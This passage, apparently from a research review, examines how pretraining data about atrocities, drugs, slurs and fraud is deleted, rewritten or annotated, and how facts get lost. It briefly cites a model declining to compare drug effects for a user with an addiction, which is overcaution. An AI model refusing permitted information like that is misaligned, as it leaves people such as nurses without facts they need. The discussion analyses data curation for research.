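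Minder and colleagues suggest that the drop may be random variation, or that the model used some of its limited capacity for the persona instead of factual knowledge. The training schedule could also have contributed, because nearly three quarters of the midtraining sequences trained the model only to write comments. But the proportion was similar for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, so the schedule can't fully explain the drop.

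Regular safety verdicts also had little effect on general ability. Li and colleagues' verdict-trained model averaged 46.8% on their six tests, 0.8 points below their ordinary model. A variant that added a short hint about the next passage to each verdict scored 48.8%, 1.2 points above the ordinary model. Because there was only one model of each kind, neither difference is good evidence of harm or benefit.

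Deleting all text about unsafe outcomes in MedSafetyWorld caused a much larger drop, nearly 20 points on legitimate questions. Li and colleagues conclude that the model had too little data left to answer safe questions well.

Part of this drop follows from the design of the test. One of its three kinds of legitimate question asks about the unsafe effects of a drug, as a patient worried about side effects might, and the filter had removed the text that answers such questions. If the three kinds were equally common and accuracy on the other two did not change, a fall of about 59 points on the side-effect questions would account for the entire drop. The model might therefore have had a gap in one subject rather than a general weakness, though either way a patient who needs the warning is worse off. Separate scores for the three kinds of question would show whether the weakness was general.

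### A test of fact retention

A direct test would follow individual facts from the original page into the rewrite, and then into the model. Yu and Xiong's comparison of key points in original and rewritten pages is a precedent for the first part. The full test has four steps:

1. Take a sample of pages that the pipeline would rewrite, and list the checkable facts on each, such as names, dates, places and quantities.
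2. Look for each fact in the complete rewrite, and record whether it is kept, missing or changed.
3. Train some models with the original pages, some with the rewrites and some with neither. Keep the rest of the data and the total number of tokens as similar as possible.
4. Ask every model about every fact, without giving answer options.

The checkable facts on the Duluth postcard page, for example, include the town, the year, the number of victims and the popularity of such postcards as souvenirs. Maini and colleagues print only the opening of the rewritten conversation, which contains none of these facts, so a fair check would have to search the rest.

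In the following invented example, the rewrites keep 700 of the 1,000 facts in the sample, and the other 300 are missing or changed. The last three columns give the number of facts each kind of model recalls correctly.

| Facts | Number | Trained on originals | Trained on rewrites | Trained on neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept in the rewrite | 700 | 280 | 245 | 70 |
| Missing or changed | 300 | 120 | 36 | 30 |
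| Total | 1,000 | 400 | 281 | 100 |

The model trained on rewrites recalls 119 fewer facts than the model trained on originals. Of these, 84 are facts that the rewriting model dropped or changed, so they were lost in the text. The other 35 were still in the rewritten pages, but the model failed to learn or recall them. In general, if the rewrites keep a share $s$ of the facts, the loss in accuracy is

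$$\underbrace{(1-s)(o_m-r_m)}_{\text{lost in the text}}+\underbrace{s\,(o_k-r_k)}_{\text{lost in the model}}$$

Here $o$ and $r$ are the accuracies of the models trained on originals and on rewrites. The subscript $k$ stands for facts that the rewrites keep, and $m$ for those that are missing or changed. In the example, $s$ is 0.7, and the loss is $0.3 \times (0.40-0.12) + 0.7 \times (0.40-0.35)$, or 8.4 plus 3.5 points.

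If most facts are lost during rewriting, the developer should change the prompt or use a more faithful rewriting model. If the rewritten text keeps them but the trained model doesn't learn them, it may help to state each fact more plainly or repeat it in several rewrites.

The table needs its last column because a model can learn the same fact from other pages. The model trained on neither version still recalls 100 facts, so the original pages added 300 and the rewrites added 181, or about 60% as many. Without this third group of models, a researcher might credit the rewrites with knowledge that came from an encyclopedia. A second quiz, on facts from pages that the pipeline never flagged, would show whether the rewritten text had displaced other knowledge.

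### Making the test practical

Small models forget most facts they have seen only once, so a quiz on facts that each appear on only one page might give near-zero scores for every model. A researcher could instead choose facts that occur on several flagged pages, or insert invented facts into the pages before the pipeline rewrites them. Using invented facts also ensures that the model didn't learn them elsewhere.

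Minder and colleagues prepared a similar experiment on annotation. They added a small number of documents to their training data, some of which describe fictional science, and varied how many of these carried comments. They planned to study what the models would learn to treat as true, but did not pursue the experiment. They released the documents with their training data and models, so another group could quiz those models on the fictional science. This would test whether comments interfere with learning, though it wouldn't test rewriting.

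Repeated training runs are manageable at this scale. Minder and colleagues needed 790 GPU-hours to pretrain a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. Four runs for each of the three versions would take about 9,500 GPU-hours, less than the team used to write its comments. Sam and colleagues trained each model on 32 GPUs for six to seven days, and twelve runs of that length would take about 60,000 GPU-hours. The shorter runs would be enough to estimate how much scores vary by chance and to detect a large loss of knowledge, although the results might not hold for models that learn far more facts.

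The wording of the quiz can also affect scores, because models trained on conversations may do better with questions, and models trained on articles with unfinished sentences. Each fact should therefore appear in both forms, with a few examples to show what kind of answer is expected. Changed facts should be counted separately, because confidently repeating the wrong year is a different problem from not having learned the year.

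### Knowledge that is lost or only hard to reach

A post-trained model may refuse to answer a question about a massacre or an overdose even when it could answer correctly. Researchers should therefore quiz the base model first and, in later rounds, count refusals separately from wrong answers.

Suppressed knowledge can also return during unrelated training, as O'Brien and colleagues found with Wikipedia text. Shang and colleagues ran a similar test by fine-tuning three models on school mathematics. They used one of O'Brien's filtered models, an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model whose knowledge of hazardous biology they had suppressed after pretraining, and a copy of the ordinary model that they had trained to imitate the filtered one.

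| Model | Biology score before | Biology score after | General ability before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered before pretraining | 24.6% | 25.2% | 42.2% |
| Suppressed after pretraining | 28.1% | 36.3% | 56.9% |
| Trained to imitate the filtered model | 31.3% | 32.0% | 51.4% |

The 8-point rise in the second row must come from knowledge that was still in the model. With only a quiz before fine-tuning, this model would have seemed to have forgotten more than the imitating one. The stable score in the third row is weaker evidence, because that model also started with the knowledge, and training on a more closely related subject might still bring it back.

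The same check would help explain why the model failed to recall 35 facts that were present in the rewrites in the invented example. A researcher could fine-tune the model on half of the facts it got wrong and quiz it on the other half, choosing the halves so that neither gives away answers to the other. If the score on the second half rises clearly, the model had learned some of those facts from the rewrites but could not retrieve them.

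## Kinds of text in which rewriting removes what matters

Maini and colleagues illustrate rewriting with the Duluth postcard page. In June 1920 a white mob in Duluth killed three Black men, and someone sold a photograph of the bodies as a postcard. The page consists of a short caption to that postcard and the website's comment form. Maini and colleagues print the first four turns of the conversation that replaced the page.

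| Detail | Original caption | Printed part of the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Duluth, Minnesota | "our country" |
| Year | 1920 | "a long time ago" |
| Victims | Three, all Black | "some people" |
| Scene | Two hanging, one on the ground | People "hanging from trees" |
| Postcards | Popular souvenirs in the U.S. | One postcard, with no mention of a trade |
| Cause | Not given | Racism and "a lack of understanding" |

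The missing facts may appear later in the conversation, but the rewrite also adds trees, which aren't in the caption and are wrong. The mob threw a rope over a light pole, according to the Minnesota Historical Society's *Duluth Lynchings*. Without Sanctuary, an online collection of lynching photographs, includes a copy of the postcard with "hanged to a pole" written on the back. The rewriting model had only the caption and apparently added trees because they are part of the usual image of a lynching. Yu and Xiong found similar additions in their tests, including a mention of the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand added to a list of five facts about the Gallipoli campaign.

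The place matters because, as the Minnesota Historical Society points out, many people believe that lynching happened only in the South. The souvenir trade also matters as evidence of public approval. Minnesota Public Radio (2001) reports that the crowd parted for the photographer and that car headlights lit the scene. "Some people" who "did very hurtful things" could be a handful of cruel individuals, but the Historical Society puts the crowd at 10,000. In Smithsonian magazine's *One Hundred Years Ago, a Lynch Mob Killed Three Men in Minnesota*, the author Michael Fedo describes a "collective amnesia" about the killings, which a text without the town or the year does little to correct.

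The rewrite improves on the caption by naming racism as a cause. It could have done this without losing anything, as in this invented version: "This postcard shows three Black people murdered in Duluth, Minnesota, in 1920. Two are hanging and one lies on the ground. Americans bought such pictures as souvenirs, which shows how openly many of them accepted racist murder." The losses in the printed excerpt therefore seem to come from the format and the prompt, and a developer could avoid them.

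### Two audits of deletion

One example can't show how often rewriting does this kind of damage. Two recent studies suggest which texts are at risk, although both examine only deletion.

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested four filters for pretraining data and three guardrails (models that block unsafe requests or answers during use) on sentences from Common Crawl that mention a person's gender or region of origin. Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and decided whether each should be removed. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences flagged by the filters and 91.3% of those flagged by the guardrails.

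These percentages are only a rough guide. The sample was chosen to include many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the error rate for flagged text in general could be lower. The two students agreed on 85% of the sentences, but they would have agreed on about 72% by chance, because both wanted to keep most of them.

Their reasons are more informative. Stranisci and colleagues sorted them into categories and counted the sentences in each.

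| Subject | Reason to remove | Sentences | Reason to keep | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Invitations to risky behaviour | 35 | Practical information | 76 |
| Politics | Slanted framing | 17 | Political viewpoint | 54 |
| Race | Racialised objectification | 32 | Representation of a group | 37 |
| Sex work | Sexualised commodification | 41 | Visibility of sex workers | 22 |
| Hate | Hate speech and discrimination | 14 | First-person testimony | 16 |

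The systems also flagged sentences about some groups more often than sentences about others. Qwen3Guard, for example, flagged 68.3% of the sentences about transgender people and 43.6% of those about cisgender people. For women and men, the rates were 56.5% and 42.1%. Stranisci and colleagues calculated these rates only on sentences that at least one filter had already caught, so they aren't rates for ordinary web text. One of those filters, a list of sexual words, matched 76.8% of the sentences about transgender people and 48.5% of those about cisgender people. Part of the gap between these two groups may therefore reflect a higher share of sexual text among the sentences about transgender people.

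*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and applied seven filters to mentions of named people. The list of sexual words removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of the mentions of Western men. For all five filters aimed at harmful text, the group that lost the largest share of its mentions was a group of women. Some of these removals are intended, since the occupation the filters removed most often among Western women was pornographic actor. But the filters may also remove a news report about an actor's working conditions, because it can contain the same words as an advertisement.

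A rewriting pipeline also has to select its pages. If its classifier flags the same groups too often, the model will still be trained on text about them, but more of that text will be in the rewriting model's words and less in the groups' own. Neither study measured this or tested the scorer that SafeLM uses. The students also judged whether text should be removed, so their verdicts can't be read as objections to rewriting. One sentence they wanted to keep explains how doctors examine a wart, and it would lose little in a faithful rewrite, though testimony could lose a great deal.

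### Records and testimony of atrocity

A record of an atrocity is valuable for its names, places, dates and numbers, and for its account of who did what to whom. In testimony, the witness's own words also matter. These details rarely help anyone commit a crime. The risk comes mostly from language that expresses the perpetrators' point of view, such as a proud caption, a euphemism for murder, or a claim that the victims deserved it.

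A good rewrite would therefore change the point of view but keep the facts. The SafeWeb prompts instead tell the model to remove or rephrase "traumatic" content, which in testimony is often the very fact that should be kept. Maini and colleagues also include "mob lynching" and "commit genocide" in their list of harmful phrases, so a rewrite can lower its count of harmful phrases by no longer naming the crime.

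*Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026), which tests whether models repeat false versions of history, uses a stricter standard. An answer fails if it leaves out the severity of the atrocity or doesn't identify the main group of victims. The printed part of the Duluth conversation would fail because it never says that the victims were Black. Developers could apply the same two rules to every rewritten page about an atrocity.

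A moral comment doesn't make up for a missing fact. In *High-Risk Memories?*, Makhortykh, Vziatysheva and Sydorova (2026) asked three chatbots 74 questions about Second World War atrocities in Ukraine, in English, Ukrainian and Russian. Even the best combination of chatbot and language agreed fully with the historians' account only about half the time. The answers also moralised inconsistently across languages and events. The chatbots date from September 2023, so the accuracy figures are out of date, but the argument about moral language still applies. Makhortykh and colleagues warn that using the same abstract phrases for very different atrocities makes the history less precise, and that moralising about some victims more than others creates a hierarchy among them.

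Hostile text from the past is harder to handle, because its offensive wording is itself the evidence. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes language models trained only on Polish text from before 1918. When prompted with a period phrase about "the Jewish question", one of them produced the stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The developers left the models unsanitised because suppressing such output would make them less useful for historical research. That makes sense for a research tool. A general assistant also needs to be able to describe what people wrote, but it should not endorse their views. Adding a comment to the training text that identifies the prejudice can serve both purposes.

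### Health information that reduces harm

Health information is often useful because it gives a specific number or name, such as how much of a medicine is dangerous, which two drugs a person must not combine, or which symptoms call for an ambulance. Most of the risk comes from advice on hiding misuse, deceiving a doctor or choosing a method of self-harm.

*CARES* (2025), a set of test questions for medical models, includes both harmless and harmful questions. One harmless question asks for the clinical guidelines on tapering off benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, under medical supervision. A harmful one asks how to increase tolerance to sleeping medication without the doctor noticing. Both concern how the body adapts to a sedative, and the second is harmful mainly because it involves deceiving the doctor. A model rewriting that question could remove the deception and still keep the pharmacology.

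Other guidelines limit how much detail a text can give. *Aegis2.0* (2025), a dataset for training guardrails, allows general information about a drug's composition and effects, and even an account of how people manufacture it, but not step-by-step instructions. This rule is sensible for manufacture but poor for safer use, where the details protect the reader. For example, a warning that mixing drugs can be dangerous is useless unless it names the drugs.

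The right amount of detail also depends on the reader. In an example from *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025), a model declines to compare the effects of illegal drugs because the user has a drug addiction, but a nurse might need that comparison. An assistant can take the user into account, whereas a page of training text has no particular reader. The SafeWeb prompts treat every reader as a schoolchild, so a model trained on such pages may lack facts that an adult needs.

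Text about sexual health has the same problem. A useful page names body parts and sexual acts plainly, because readers need to know which acts can spread an infection and what prevents it. Non-graphic sexual content scores 3 on SafeLM's safety scale, so such a page would probably go to the rewriting model.

False advice is the clearest case for rewriting. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, about 27% of a model's test answers were still misaligned after a set of bad medical answers was deleted from its fine-tuning data. Adding correct answers to other medical questions reduced this to 23%, and correcting the bad answers reduced it to about 19%, so part of the benefit came from having more correct medical text. A second set of runs was too noisy to confirm the difference between adding and correcting answers, and neither set tested pretraining.

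### Slurs in the speech of the people they target

Members of a minority sometimes reclaim a slur, using it for themselves with pride or humour. The same word then carries both the value and the risk, and whether it is friendly or an attack depends only on who is speaking and to whom. One sentence in Stranisci and colleagues' audit comes from a film review that praises "a blonde baby dyke and the African-American drag queen". Automated systems flagged it, but the students would have kept it. Earlier studies had found that systems for detecting harmful speech misread reclaimed slurs, and that filtering by identity terms can make a model worse at handling the language of the groups those terms describe.

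The SafeWeb prompts can't preserve reclaimed slurs, because they require every sentence to be safe when read in isolation, and a reclaimed slur out of context looks the same as an insult. The rewriting model has to drop the word or explain why it is offensive, so the model in training learns only the hostile meaning.

Smaller edits don't solve the problem. *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?* (2026) compares rewriting a whole toxic sentence with changing only the words marked as harmful. A full rewrite can distort the speaker's attitude or add a new frame, while a narrow edit can leave an insulting claim in place. In reclaimed speech, a narrow edit would remove the reclaimed word, which is the part that matters.

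Annotation keeps the word, but the comment can still misjudge it. The article on hate speech in Minder and colleagues' constitution condemns slurs used to attack but allows educational and documentary uses. Their instructions still require the commenting model to cite that article even for a single slur in passing. A comment could explain that the writer is talking about herself, but the model processes only part of the page, which may not yet show who is speaking. If the comments often get this wrong, the assistant could learn to treat a community's ordinary speech as a moral problem.

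### Examples of abuse and fraud

A model meant to warn people about manipulation has to recognise it, so the useful parts of an example are its wording, tone and order of events. For example, a fraudster might write to a pensioner, "You're the only one who really listens to me. Let's keep this between us." A rewrite might replace this with "Fraudsters sometimes pretend to be fond of their victims and ask for secrecy." A model trained only on the rewrite would learn the general pattern but might miss the original message, which mentions neither money nor crime.

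Stranisci and Hardmeier cite a 2024 finding that removing toxic text from pretraining data makes models worse at identifying toxic text. Rewriting could have the same effect if it replaces every abusive message with a description of it.

Even a neutral rewrite has this drawback. Jiang defines the task as finding a version $y$ of the original text $x$ that meets a safety criterion and otherwise changes as little as possible:

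$$\min_{y}\ \Delta(x,y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(y)=1$$

Here $\Delta$ measures the distance between the two texts, and $h(y)$ is 1 if the new version meets the criterion. Jiang's prompt for toxic text accordingly asks the model to keep the facts and add no opinions. This prompt would have suited the Duluth caption much better than a conversation with a child. But if the criterion is that no abusive language remains, even the closest acceptable version of an abusive message no longer sounds abusive. The developer has to choose $\Delta$ and $h$ separately for each kind of text. For testimony, $\Delta$ should heavily penalise the loss of a name, and for a fraudulent message it should penalise changes to the wording.

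The risk comes from instructions that only an offender needs, which appear mostly in guides written for offenders. Messages that victims received contain fewer of these instructions, so keeping the messages adds little risk.

### Whose morality the comments express

Minder and colleagues wrote their constitution with several AI agents and drew closely on the one Anthropic published for its Claude models. Few readers will object to their articles against murder and torture, but other articles involve more disputed judgements. For example, acknowledging systemic disadvantage counts in favour of a text, and dismissing climate harm counts against it. People who value equality or a healthy environment may still disagree about these applications.

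The team tried to limit the problem. They left drug use, sex work and civil disobedience out of the constitution's list of serious wrongs because laws on them differ. Under the writing guidelines, the commenting model should avoid a moralising tone and set out a disagreement instead of taking a side. But the judge that checked the comments scored them only on relevance, specificity, citations and voice, so the high acceptance rates aren't evidence that the comments were fair to both sides.

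SafeWeb has no written constitution. In their published prompts, Maini and colleagues tell the rewriting model to remove "propaganda-like" content but don't define propaganda, so the model applies whatever standard it acquired in its own training.

This matters most for political text. One sentence in the audit accuses the Democratic Party of using asylum to bring in future voters. All three guardrails flagged it, but one of the students thought that removing such text would lose a political point of view. The sentence combines an allegation about a party's motives, which a model should be able to question, with a position on immigration that many voters hold. A rewriting model that treats the whole sentence as propaganda would remove both. If this happens on thousands of pages, a model trained on them will rarely see the position as its supporters would put it. Makhortykh and colleagues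 add that moralising answers can make a chatbot appear to have a moral authority that it doesn't have.

The best reply is that every model picks up values from somewhere, and outsiders can at least read and criticise a published constitution, whereas the web pages and human ratings that shape an ordinary assistant are much harder to examine. A critic can even cite the constitution against the method. Article 3.5 counts undisclosed nudging toward conclusions as a violation, so a developer who follows it should tell users that the model learned from millions of moral comments.

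Annotation leaves the source intact, so the model also learns the argument in its author's words. Another team can delete the comments and write new ones based on a different constitution. If the text had been rewritten, that team would have to go back to the original pages.

The reply is convincing on openness, but the people affected still have no say in what the constitution contains. A single voice also still shapes the assistant, which is the purpose of the method. A developer could add comments based on several constitutions to contested pages, but that would weaken the consistent character that Minder and colleagues want the assistant to have. A more modest option is to leave contested political pages without comments unless they contain threats or clear falsehoods.

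### Choosing a treatment

The rules below are judgements based on where the value and the risk lie in each kind of text, because none of these studies trained models on each kind of text under all four treatments.

| Kind of text | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Records and testimony of atrocity | Keep |
| Perpetrators' propaganda and hostile historical text | Annotate, stating who wrote it and what it leaves out |
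| Accurate information on health, drugs and sex | Keep, including doses and plain names |
| False or dangerous health advice | Rewrite by correcting the facts |
| Methods of suicide | Delete the method and keep advice on getting help |
| Minority speech that discusses or reclaims slurs | Keep |
| Slurs used to attack | Annotate |
| Messages from fraudsters and abusers | Annotate, pointing out the warning signs |
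| Guides for fraudsters and abusers | Rewrite from the victim's side, without the steps that only an offender needs |
| Sexual content involving children | Delete |
| Rare technical methods for causing mass harm | Delete in every form |

If a developer can't tell whether the exact wording matters, annotation is safer than rewriting because it is easier to undo. This doesn't apply to the last two rows, where the text itself is dangerous.

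Before accepting a rewrite, the developer should compare its facts with those of the original. They should reject any version that omits or contradicts a detail that must be kept, or that adds a detail the original doesn't support, such as the trees in the Duluth conversation.
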